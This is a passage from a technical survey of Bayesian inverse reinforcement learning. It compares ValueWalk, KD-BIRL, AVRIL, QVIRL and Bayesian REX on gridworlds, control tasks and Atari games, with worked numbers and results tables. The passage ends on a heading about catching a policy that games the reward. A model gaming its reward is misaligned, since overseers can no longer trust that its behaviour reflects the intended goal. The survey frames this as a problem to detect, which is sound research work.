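Bajgar and colleagues nevertheless found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples, possibly because their demonstrations determined most of the policy. If all the plausible Q-values share the same best actions, the determinant is a constant and cancels. With few demonstrations, omitting it could amount to using a different prior, which in this example would favour rewards that make the agent stay where it is.

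The rewards computed along the way also provably form a valid Markov chain for the reward posterior. The proof requires as many values as rewards, so when the reward depends only on the state, ValueWalk samples one value per state instead of one per state-action pair. A reward with only a few feature weights doesn't meet this requirement, and most lists of Q-values then correspond to no reward of that form. That may be why *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used PolicyWalk for its structured environment.

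### Following the gradient

PolicyWalk's small steps give highly correlated samples, but with larger steps it would reject most proposals. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead treats the current point as a ball on a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. It gives the ball a random push and follows its path, which the slope bends towards probable regions. The end of the path becomes the next proposal. ValueWalk uses a version called the no-U-turn sampler, which stops the path when it starts to double back.

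Each step along the path uses the gradient of the log posterior, which is easy to calculate from Q-values. The log-likelihood of an observed action rises with that action's Q-value at a rate of β(1 − *P*(*a* | *s*)). At the first proposal in the example, when the demonstrator is seen leaving room 1, the log-likelihood has a slope of 0.27 in the Q-value of leaving and −0.27 in the Q-value of staying. The gradient of the log prior comes from applying the chain rule to the subtraction that gives the rewards.

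The maximum in that subtraction has kinks where two actions tie, so Bajgar and colleagues replace it with an average weighted heavily towards the best action. These weights also depend on the Q-values, but the printed determinant omits this dependence, so it is only approximate near ties.

### Speed against PolicyWalk

The first test used a 3 × 3 grid with a reward of 10 in the top right corner and −30 in the cell to its left. Both methods used 50 demonstration steps and a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 for each reward. ValueWalk drew 1,000 samples and PolicyWalk a million, because PolicyWalk's samples were much more correlated. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two methods for any of the nine rewards.

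Bajgar and colleagues then measured speed on larger versions of the grid. They also ran PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, to separate the benefit of better proposals from the benefit of using Q-values. The table gives the seconds per effective sample, which accounts for correlated samples carrying less information than independent ones.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
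| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo accounts for a factor of 13 and the switch to Q-values for the remaining factor of 24. At these rates, a thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk nearly three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes.

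### Continuous states and unknown dynamics

A finite table can't hold the Q-values for a continuous state space, so ValueWalk samples the parameters of a neural network that outputs them. It then computes the corresponding rewards at a chosen set of state-action pairs and evaluates their probability density under a Gaussian-process prior.

The sum over next states becomes an integral, which ValueWalk can approximate with samples from a model of the environment. If only recorded trajectories are available, it uses the single next state that was recorded. This is exact in a deterministic environment but can be badly wrong in a stochastic one. Suppose an action leads equally often to a state worth 10 and a state worth 0, and γ is 0.9. The computed reward is then 4.5 too low if the recorded state is the one worth 10, and 4.5 too high if it is the one worth 0.

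The continuous algorithm also drops the determinant. The number of network parameters generally differs from the number of rewards evaluated, so the matrix isn't square and has no determinant. The resulting distribution depends on the choice of network and evaluation points, and the proof for finite problems doesn't apply to it.

For finite problems with unknown dynamics, Bajgar and colleagues describe two options. The simpler one is to estimate the transition probabilities from observed frequencies and evaluate the prior only for state-action pairs in the data. The fully Bayesian one is to put a prior on the transition probabilities as well and sample them together with the Q-values.

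### Continuous control against AVRIL

The main baseline in continuous state spaces was AVRIL, a variational method that keeps only a point estimate of the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues compared it with ValueWalk on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Neither method could use a simulator during learning. They gave each method between 1 and 15 expert trajectories, repeated the training with five sets of demonstrations, and tested each learned policy on 300 episodes.

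Both methods came close to the expert's performance with 15 trajectories, but ValueWalk needed fewer. It also predicted the expert's actions better when data were scarce. On LunarLander, AVRIL at first gave held-out expert actions an average log probability of about −10, or a probability of about 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 4 for guessing at random among the four actions. As the number of trajectories grew, ValueWalk's predictions became more accurate and more certain, while AVRIL's tended to become less certain.

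Bajgar and colleagues suggest that ValueWalk did better because it represents uncertainty about the Q-values. ValueWalk also used smaller networks than AVRIL, but AVRIL did no better with networks of the same size. They set the length scale of ValueWalk's prior by hand from the demonstrations, which may also have helped.

ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. Once trained, the ValueWalk apprentice chose each action in less than a millisecond.

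### A reference for small problems

ValueWalk's samples can show where a faster method goes wrong, because MCMC doesn't assume a shape for the posterior. On the 3 × 3 grid, the demonstrators might have gone to the top right corner because it had a positive reward, or because it ended the episode and let them escape negative rewards in the other cells. The corner's reward was negative only in samples that also had negative rewards elsewhere. Some of the reward distributions were also strongly skewed. A variational method that gave each cell an independent Gaussian would miss both the dependence between rewards and the skew.

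In their 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues used ValueWalk as the reference for 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with 5,000 samples for each. Its 90% credible intervals contained the true reward in 88.8% of states. The small shortfall may have arisen because the test made the 10% of states with the highest rewards terminal, while the prior treated terminal states like any others.

Larger problems remain difficult because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has to explore every dimension of the posterior, including those the demonstrations barely constrain, and each proposal takes many gradient calculations. The LunarLander network had two hidden layers of only 24 units. Active learning multiplies the computation because the learner needs a new posterior after every query. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reran its sampler from scratch each time.

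### Updating only the relevant states

Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, kept PolicyWalk's planning step but tried to reduce the number of sampling steps. They argued that demonstrations from one small part of a large state space provide little information about rewards far away, so sampling those rewards wastes time.

Their sampler picks a state at random and keeps it with a probability that depends on how similar it is to the demonstrated states. If it keeps the state, it proposes a change to that state's reward. Otherwise, it picks again. The sampler also raises the usual acceptance ratio to a power that grows over time, which concentrates the samples near peaks of the posterior.

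*Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (Michini, 2013) describes a test on a 15 × 15 grid divided into five rooms, with 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The original sampler took about 600 iterations to converge, and its policy then disagreed with about 500 of the 5,000 demonstrated actions. Adding the growing power made convergence about three times as fast. Adding the focus on relevant states as well made it about ten times as fast as the original and reduced the disagreements by about half. The demonstrator chose actions at random 5% of the time, so even a policy based on the true reward would disagree with about 190 of them.

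The changes that sped up the sampler also distorted the posterior. The power started at 25, so a move to a reward function 90% as probable as the current one had a 7% chance of acceptance instead of 90%. The samples therefore greatly understate the uncertainty. Choosing relevant states more often would not bias the samples in the long run, but in the narrower of Michini's two versions, the sampler almost never updated states the demonstrator hadn't visited. The rewards of those states stayed at the starting value, so they look certain even though there is the least evidence about them.

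### Learning the likelihood from other tasks

Kernel-density Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning removes planning from the sampler altogether. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, assume that the learner already has demonstrations from several training tasks with known rewards. In a hospital, for example, doctors' notes might state the goals of past treatments. The method estimates the likelihood of a new demonstration from these examples:

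$$\hat p(s,a\mid R)=\sum_j w_j(R)\,K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big).$$

Here *K* measures how similar the new step is to step *j* in the training data. The weight *w*<sub>j</sub>(*R*) increases as the reward behind step *j* gets closer to the candidate *R*, and the weights sum to one. Suppose a step makes up 30% of the behaviour in one training task and 5% in another. If the tasks have total weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is about 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25. The calculation needs neither Q-values nor β, but it assumes that the new demonstrator behaves like the earlier ones.

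Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the same behaviour as the true reward, given enough data and training rewards that cover the reward space well. Good coverage quickly becomes impractical as the number of reward parameters grows. With Gaussian weights, as in their experiments, a likelihood built from *m* training rewards can vary in at most *m* − 1 directions of the reward space.

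This limit makes one of their results hard to explain. On a 2 × 2 grid, the training rewards were (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and the true reward was (0, 0, 0, 1). With these training rewards, the formula depends only on the difference between the first two states' rewards, so under their uniform prior, the posteriors for the third and fourth states' rewards should stay uniform. Mandyam and colleagues instead report a posterior concentrated around the true reward, which the formula can't produce from those two training tasks alone. On a 5 × 5 grid with three training tasks, the posterior mean was highest in the correct corner but wrong in some other states.

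Mandyam and colleagues therefore recommend describing the reward with a few feature weights. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features and used four training tasks. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated steps from the new task, their method's regret was lower than AVRIL's or about the same. AVRIL was normally given only the new task's demonstrations, so they also tested it with a prior fitted to the training rewards, and its regret then varied much more than their method's. The true reward in these tests was a weighted sum of the same three features, so the results don't show how the method would perform if the compression lost information that mattered to the doctor.

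## Variational approximations: from AVRIL to QVIRL

Variational inference can replace ValueWalk's hours of sampling with minutes of optimisation. Two methods use it for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. AVRIL (2021) keeps a distribution over rewards but only one set of Q-values. QVIRL (2026) keeps a distribution over Q-values and derives the rewards from it.

### The variational objective

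Let *q*(*R*) be a candidate approximation to the posterior. The usual measure of its distance from the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log of the ratio between the two densities:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid D)\big)=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q(R)}{P(R\mid D)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It can't be computed directly, because *P*(*R* | *D*) contains the intractable denominator of Bayes' rule, *P*(*D*). Substituting Bayes' rule and rearranging isolates that term:

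$$\log P(D)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid D)\big)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log P(D\mid R)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,P(R)\big).$$

Since *P*(*D*) doesn't depend on *q*, any increase in the right-hand side reduces the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because it cannot exceed log *P*(*D*). Its first term favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, and its second keeps *q* close to the prior.

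In the three-reward example from the introduction, the demonstrator chose the first action three times, which left rewards A and C with a probability of 49.9% each and B with 0.1%. The table compares some possible approximations.

| Approximation | Expected log-likelihood | Divergence from prior | ELBO | Divergence from posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | −0.39 | 0.40 | −0.79 | 0 |
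| Half A, half C | −0.38 | 0.41 | −0.79 | 0.001 |
| A only | −0.38 | 1.10 | −1.48 | 0.69 |
| The prior, a third each | −2.38 | 0 | −2.38 | 1.60 |

Leaving out C, which has half of the posterior probability, gives a divergence of 0.69, while keeping a third of the probability on B gives 1.60. The divergence is an average under *q*, so missing a plausible reward increases it much less than putting probability on a reward to which the posterior gives almost no probability. Blei and colleagues attribute variational inference's tendency to underestimate variance to this objective.

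The same structure also works with scores other than a likelihood. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the divergence from the prior but replaces the log-likelihood with a penalty for violating first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution of returns dominates another if its returns are at least as likely to exceed any given threshold. The result is a distribution over rewards whose width depends on the scale of the penalty.

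With the Boltzmann likelihood, the first term is the hard part. Improving *q* by gradient steps requires calculating how the Q-values change with the reward, which means differentiating through a planning algorithm.

### AVRIL: a reward encoder and a Q-network

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning), a method designed for hospitals, where a learner can't try out policies on patients and has no model of how they will respond. AVRIL therefore learns only from recorded trajectories.

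AVRIL trains two networks together. The reward encoder takes a state, or a state and action, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over its reward. The Q-network outputs a single Q-value for each action. If *s′* and *a′* are the next recorded state and action, the Q-network implies a reward of *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) for the current step. Because this formula uses the action the demonstrator took next, the Q-values are those of the demonstrator's own policy instead of the optimal one.

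AVRIL doesn't require the implied reward to equal the encoder's mean, only to be reasonably probable under the encoder's Gaussian. This soft constraint becomes the last term of the objective, which AVRIL maximises:

$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')\in D}\Big[\log P(a\mid s,Q)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R(s,a))\,\|\,P(R(s,a))\big)+\lambda\log q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

The weight λ sets the strength of the constraint. The first term alone is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state and ignores rewards. Chan and van der Schaar show that if the implied reward equals the encoder's mean and the prior is standard normal, the second term adds a penalty of half the squared implied reward, so AVRIL becomes behaviour cloning that favours rewards close to zero.

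The objective is no longer a lower bound on the evidence, because AVRIL replaces the average log-likelihood over rewards with the log-likelihood of one Q-function. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that learning a single Q-function for a distribution of rewards is theoretically suspect. They intend the Q-network to give a policy that reflects the expected reward.

The main test of AVRIL used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, with one decision per patient per day. One task was to predict whether doctors put the patient on a ventilator, and a second added the choice of antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision in both tasks, but the margins were small. On the ventilator task, every method had a 90% to 92% chance of ranking a random ventilated case above a random unventilated one.

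The inferred rewards looked medically sensible. The reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, and in a linear version of the reward, blood pressure had the largest weight. A new policy trained on the inferred reward performed almost as well as AVRIL's own policy. In simulated control tasks, AVRIL reached the demonstrator's performance, though it sometimes needed more trajectories than specialised imitation methods.

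These tests measure predictions and policies, not whether the reward distribution has the right width. Only a gridworld map showed the uncertainty directly, with a high standard deviation where the demonstrator had rarely been. That is the right general pattern, but it would also appear if every standard deviation were ten times too small.

### Why one Q-function makes the posterior too narrow

Once the Q-values are fixed, the Bellman equation determines a single reward function. The true posterior is spread over many Q-functions, each with its own reward function, but AVRIL does not represent this spread.

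Suppose a task has a single state and two actions that end it, and the actions' rewards have independent standard normal priors. The demonstrator's choices reveal only the difference between the rewards, so the sum keeps its prior spread. The posterior standard deviation of each reward therefore stays at or above 0.71, however many choices the learner sees. In AVRIL, a reward's spread comes instead from how loose the constraint is.

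In the printed objective, λ controls this spread. Suppose the encoder has a separate mean and variance for each state and action, with a standard normal prior. If the implied reward is zero, the objective is highest at a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − λ. The number of visits doesn't affect this variance, because the likelihood doesn't depend on it and each visit adds one copy of both terms that do. For λ above 1 there is no best variance, because when the mean equals the implied reward, the objective grows without limit as the variance shrinks towards zero.

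Bajgar and colleagues tested AVRIL in both of their papers and found its posterior too narrow. In the ValueWalk paper, they ran it on the 3 × 3 grid from the previous section. The true rewards of the goal and of the obstacle beside it (−30) were extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posterior. The original AVRIL also rated the obstacle no lower than most other cells, because the demonstrator never went there and AVRIL didn't use the known dynamics. A version that used the dynamics fixed this second problem.

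The QVIRL paper varied λ in this dynamics-aware version, on a similar grid with a prior standard deviation of 66. ValueWalk's samples had standard deviations between 40 and 64. With λ at 0.2, AVRIL's standard deviations were below 0.2 in five of the nine cells. Raising λ to 0.5 pushed eight of the nine below 0.001, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

The narrow range between collapse and the prior fits the calculation above. In the dynamics-aware version, as the ValueWalk paper describes it, the divergence has one term per state, while the constraint has one for every action in that state. With five actions, the point of collapse would fall from a λ of 1 to 0.2.

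### QVIRL: a joint distribution over Q-values

QVIRL (Q-based Variational IRL) starts from ValueWalk's observation that rewards are easy to compute from Q-values. Instead of sampling Q-values, it fits a joint Gaussian to them. A network takes a state and action and outputs three things: the mean of the Q-value, its standard deviation, and an embedding, which is a short list of numbers (four in the experiments). A kernel turns the distance between two embeddings into a correlation:

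$$\mathrm{Cov}(Q_i,Q_j)=\sigma_i\,\sigma_j\,k(e_i,e_j).$$

This gives a joint distribution for any set of states and actions, including ones the demonstrator never visited. The kernel in the experiments allows only positive correlations. For rewards that depend only on the state, QVIRL can instead use one value per state and a full covariance matrix.

The covariance matters because behaviour constrains the differences between Q-values more than their level. In the two-action example, suppose the demonstrations have reduced the standard deviation of the difference to 0.3. Each reward still has a standard deviation of 0.72, and their correlation is 0.91. The closest pair of independent Gaussians, by the variational measure, has standard deviations of only 0.29. Their 90% intervals would contain the true reward about half the time.

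Covariance between successive states matters as well. The reward is the current Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state, so its variance is

$$\sigma_R^2=\sigma_Q^2+\gamma^2\sigma_{V'}^2-2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,V')$$

when the next state is certain. If both values have a standard deviation of 10 and γ is 0.9, a correlation of 0.95 gives the reward a standard deviation of 3.2. Treating the values as independent would give 13.5.

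### The maximum over actions

The value of the next state is the largest of its Q-values, and the maximum of several Gaussians isn't Gaussian. QVIRL approximates this maximum with a Gaussian, using a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. The method uses exact formulas to compute the mean and variance of the maximum of two actions' Q-values. It treats the result as a new Gaussian, repeats the calculation with the next action's Q-value, and continues until it has covered all the actions.

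Suppose two actions have mean Q-values of 9 and 8, each with a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent, their maximum has a mean of 9.20 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The mean is above 9 because the second action may be better. With a correlation of 0.9, the second action is much less likely to be better, and the mean of the maximum falls to 9.002.

The method also gives covariances between the maximum and other Q-values. To compute them, it treats the maximum as a weighted average of the actions' Q-values, with weights that reflect how likely each action is to be the best. In the independent case, the weights are 0.76 and 0.24.

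In *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables*, Hennig (2009) found that the Gaussian fit is good when one variable clearly dominates or all are similar, and poor when the true distribution has several peaks or is strongly lopsided. Bajgar and colleagues also tried using just the distribution of the action with the highest mean. This worked well in most cases, and they recommend it as a starting point for anyone reimplementing QVIRL. In the independent example, this simpler method would put the next state's value at 9 instead of 9.20, which makes the inferred reward 0.18 too high when γ is 0.9.

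### The likelihood and the loss

To score a demonstrated action, QVIRL averages its Boltzmann probability over the uncertain Q-values. This average has no known closed form. Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, give an approximation they developed for neural-network classifiers:

$$P(a\mid s)\approx\left[\sum_{a'}\exp\left(-\frac{\beta(\mu_a-\mu_{a'})}{\sqrt{1+3\beta^2v_{aa'}/\pi^2}}\right)\right]^{-1}.$$

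Here μ<sub>a</sub> is the mean Q-value of action *a*, and *v*<sub>aa′</sub> is the variance of the difference between the Q-values of *a* and *a′*. A larger variance brings the actions' probabilities closer together. If β is 2 and the mean Q-values of two actions differ by 1, the better action has a probability of 0.88 when the Q-values are certain. If each Q-value has a standard deviation of 1, the probability is 0.75 when they are independent and 0.86 when their correlation is 0.9.

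With more than two actions, these probabilities need not add up to one. For example, if the means are 1, 0 and −1 and only the first is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3, they add up to 0.96. Lu and colleagues rescale them, but the QVIRL formula as printed doesn't. Bajgar and colleagues compared the formula with 10,000 random samples for two actions and found it reasonably accurate, though less so at low correlations. Training directly on samples was unstable and gave worse results.

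*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) obtains more accurate closed-form probabilities by replacing the exponential with an S-shaped function. In inverse reinforcement learning, this would change the model of the demonstrator, because behaviour would depend on the level of the Q-values and not just their differences, as it does in the Boltzmann model. With the logistic function and a β of 1, Q-values of 1 and 0 would give the first action a probability of 0.59, while 5 and 4 would give it 0.50.

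QVIRL minimises the sum of two terms:

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log P(a\mid s)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,P(R)\big).$$

The second term compares the Gaussian reward distribution, derived from the Q-values, with the prior. In a small MDP, QVIRL can compute this term exactly over all states and actions.

This loss is similar to the negative ELBO, but it averages each action's probability over *q* before taking the log, whereas the ELBO averages the log-likelihood. This matters when the same choice recurs often. In the two-action example with β at 2, suppose the demonstrator takes the first action 90% of the time. With unlimited data, the posterior for the difference between the rewards should narrow to a single value, 1.10. The QVIRL loss only requires the average probability to be 0.9, which a *q* spread over a range of differences can also achieve, and the prior favours some spread. The loss is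 lowest at a mean of about 1.55 with a standard deviation of 0.90. The loss as printed can therefore overstate the uncertainty no matter how many demonstrations there are.

### States away from the demonstrations

In continuous spaces, QVIRL can't compare the prior and posterior everywhere, so it compares them on batches of transitions. If these transitions come only from the demonstrations, nothing trains the reward distribution in other states, and the uncertainty reported there depends on how the network extrapolates. An apprentice most needs to know how uncertain the reward is in those states.

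Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding auxiliary transitions, for example from trial runs of the current apprentice policy or from recordings of other agents. These transitions show where actions lead, which QVIRL needs for computing rewards, and give it more places to compare the rewards with the prior. They provide no evidence about the demonstrator's preferences.

When QVIRL trains in batches, it averages the divergence over the points in the batch and multiplies it by a chosen weight, so Bayes' rule no longer fixes the balance between prior and data. In the LunarLander and Highway experiments, it also learned the scale and smoothness of the prior jointly with its other parameters. The width of the posterior in these tasks therefore depends partly on tuning choices, as it did in AVRIL, although QVIRL, unlike AVRIL, represents uncertainty about the Q-values.

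### How close is the posterior?

Bajgar and colleagues tested the approximation on the 100 random 8 × 8 grids from the previous section, using ValueWalk's samples as the reference. Each learner saw five trajectories of up to five steps. For AVRIL, they chose the λ that gave the closest match to ValueWalk on ten other grids.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
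| Average log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Demonstrator's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Difference from ValueWalk's action predictions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The distance in the third row is how far, on average, probability would have to move along the reward axis to turn one distribution into the other. The last row gives the share of probability that the two methods assign to different actions.

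AVRIL's intervals were clearly too narrow. QVIRL's coverage was almost exactly right, but coverage alone is weak evidence here. The true rewards came from the same prior the learners used, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 3, so a learner that ignored the demonstrations would also achieve 90%. Its average log density would be about −2.52, not far below ValueWalk's −2.43. With at most 25 observed steps for 64 states, the demonstrations provided little information about most of the rewards.

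The distance from ValueWalk is more informative, and QVIRL's was less than a third of AVRIL's. However, QVIRL's action predictions were only slightly closer to the reference than AVRIL's. The test also had too few repeated choices to show much about whether QVIRL's posterior narrows properly as data accumulate.

These results concern the approximation, not the model of the demonstrator. The simulated demonstrators were exactly Boltzmann-rational, and the learners had the correct prior, transition probabilities and β (2). Intervals that are accurate in this test could still be wrong for a person who chooses differently.

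The better posterior led to better policies. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one 100, policies planned for the mean reward scored 75.4 with ValueWalk, 70.8 with QVIRL and −22.2 with AVRIL. Later sections cover QVIRL's use in cautious planning and active learning.

### LunarLander and Highway

For larger tasks, Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with AVRIL, behaviour cloning and *IQ-Learn* (2021), a strong imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values. As in GPIRL, these Q-values account for randomness in the demonstrator's later choices. Bajgar and colleagues also tested an ensemble of IQ-Learn models to see whether training several copies would give the same benefits as a posterior.

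The two tasks were LunarLander and Highway, a driving simulator. In Highway, the learner sees the positions and speeds of its own car and the four nearest ones, and it can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The demonstrators were again Boltzmann-rational, with a β of 3 in LunarLander and 5 in Highway, and QVIRL used the correct values.

QVIRL reached the demonstrator's level with fewer trajectories than the other methods, and its results varied less between runs. The others caught up in average return by 15 trajectories in LunarLander and three in Highway. QVIRL also predicted held-out actions well after a single trajectory, while the other methods overfitted at first and needed more data to become competitive.

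This suggests that uncertainty about Q-values helps when demonstrations are scarce. It doesn't show that the reward intervals are accurate, since there was no reference posterior for these tasks. Training took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core.

### Pong and Space Invaders

QVIRL is the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to learn from raw pixels. In two Atari games, each method received 20 demonstrations, and QVIRL took the last four screen images as input at each step. Its prior over rewards compared small patches of these images, their motion and the overall layout of the screen. The table gives the average score and the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions in five held-out games, with standard errors.

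| Method | Pong, score | Pong, log-likelihood | Space Invaders, score | Space Invaders, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.81 ± 0.49 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 ± 0.05 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.43 ± 2.27 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 ± 1.79 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.79 ± 3.80 | 658 ± 34 | −18.62 ± 0.07 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.09 ± 0.12 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 ± 1.04 |

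QVIRL's scores are within the margin of error of IQ-Learn's in both games, so keeping a posterior neither clearly hurt nor clearly improved performance. In Pong, even behaviour cloning did about as well. For comparison, *IQ-Learn* reports scores of 19 in Pong and 807 in Space Invaders from 20 demonstrations, where the demonstrators scored 21 and 823.

QVIRL's advantage in log-likelihood is large, but its log-likelihood was calculated differently from that of the other methods. QVIRL's predictions were averaged over its uncertainty, which makes them less extreme, while the other methods used single estimates. With a single estimate, the log-likelihood falls sharply whenever the demonstrator takes an action that was given a probability near zero. Dividing all the other methods' Q-values by a constant greater than one might have improved their likelihoods considerably without changing which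 action ranked highest.

QVIRL's predictions may also have been poor. Both games have six standard actions, and a uniform guess among six would have a log-likelihood of −1.79 per action. If the table gives averages per action, QVIRL did worse than that in both games. A policy can still score well in a game if it ranks the important actions correctly, even when it assigns them the wrong probabilities.

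None of these figures measures the calibration of the reward posterior. The game score depends on the apprentice's actions, and many different reward functions lead to the same actions. The held-out likelihood depends on differences between Q-values, so it can't be used to check the uncertainty about their overall level. Bajgar and colleagues had no reference samples for these games and did not measure how often the reward intervals contained the true reward. Even that measurement would be hard to interpret, because the games' rewards weren't drawn from the image-based prior, and 90% coverage is guaranteed under Bayes' rule only on average over rewards that are.

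## Posteriors from ranked behaviour: Atari games and language models

The methods so far compare each action with its alternatives, which requires Q-values. A learner does not need Q-values if someone ranks whole trajectories from worse to better. A reward function fits a ranking if it gives the better trajectory the higher total reward. The learner can compute that total by adding up the rewards along the trajectory, without working out the best behaviour.

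### The Bradley–Terry likelihood

The usual model of such comparisons comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The probability that a person ranks trajectory τ<sub>j</sub> above τ<sub>i</sub> is

$$P(\tau_j\succ\tau_i\mid R)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}+e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}},$$

where *R*(τ) is the sum of the rewards along τ. This is a Boltzmann choice between two options, with total rewards in place of Q-values. The normaliser has only two terms, and both come from trajectories the learner already has.

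The calculation gets cheaper still if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, *R*(*s*) = *w* · φ(*s*). The total is then

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}w\cdot\phi(s)=w\cdot\Phi_\tau,\qquad\Phi_\tau=\sum_{s\in\tau}\phi(s).$$

The learner adds up the features of each trajectory once. After that, testing new weights takes a few multiplications per trajectory, regardless of its length.

Suppose the two features of a shooting game are the number of enemies destroyed and the hundreds of steps survived. One game has summed features of (3, 1) and another (1, 2), and a person ranks the first game higher. With β at 1 and three equally probable weight vectors, the result is:

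| Weights | Total, first game | Total, second game | Probability of the ranking | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 73% | 46% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.2 | 60% | 37% |
| (0, 1) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 27% | 17% |

One comparison between trajectories gives less information about the reward than one good demonstration, which also shows what the demonstrator chose not to do. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, compared the two on random 6 × 6 grids. Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had an average regret of 0.044 with two optimal demonstrations, while the ranking-based method had 1.779 with two ranked random trajectories. With 20 of each, the rankings gave slightly lower regret, 0.006 against 0.009. When the ordinary method learned from 20 random trajectories instead of optimal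 demonstrations, its regret was 3.078, because it treated random behaviour as nearly optimal.

### Bayesian REX, 2020

Brown and colleagues designed Bayesian REX (Reward Extrapolation) for Atari games, where a conventional sampler would need more than ten hours of reinforcement learning for each candidate reward. Bayesian REX worked from screen images six years before QVIRL, but it needed rankings, and its posterior covered only the last layer of a neural network.

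For each of five games, the learner received 12 demonstrations by partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores. Brown and colleagues hid the on-screen score and number of lives. They first trained a network to turn the last four frames into 64 features. Its training tasks included predicting the rankings, predicting the action and the time between two frames, and reconstructing the image. They then froze the features and sampled only the 64 weights that combine them into a reward.

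The sampler takes a small random step from the current weights, rescales the result to length 1 and accepts or rejects it with the usual MCMC test. Computing the trajectory totals for each proposal takes only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, so 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. In the experiments, Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth after that.

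The rescaling is needed because comparisons, like choices, can't separate the scale of the reward from β. But with the length and β both fixed at 1, the scale of the features determines how reliable the rankings are assumed to be, and that scale is a by-product of training. In the game Beam Rider, the predicted totals of the two weakest test policies differed by 5.6. Under the likelihood, a gap of that size implies a 99.6% chance of a correct ranking.

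The 12 demonstrations form 66 pairs, and the likelihood multiplies their probabilities as if each pair were judged separately. But all 66 come from a single ranking, and Qiao and Beling's preference graphs have the same problem. If all 12 trajectories were equally good, each possible ranking should have a probability of about one in 479 million. The product gives one in 74 billion billion, so it penalises near-indifference far too heavily. The labels also hide near-ties. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that preferences of 51% and 99% get the same label, which harms calibration.

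Brown and colleagues trained policies on the mean reward and the MAP reward and compared them with T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single reward function to the same rankings. The table gives average game scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | MAP reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
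| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Both policies beat the best demonstration in every game, which a policy that copied the demonstrator would be unlikely to do. The policy trained on the mean reward also beat T-REX in three games. The posterior may not be the reason, since T-REX learned its features without the extra training tasks.

### Catching a policy that games the reward

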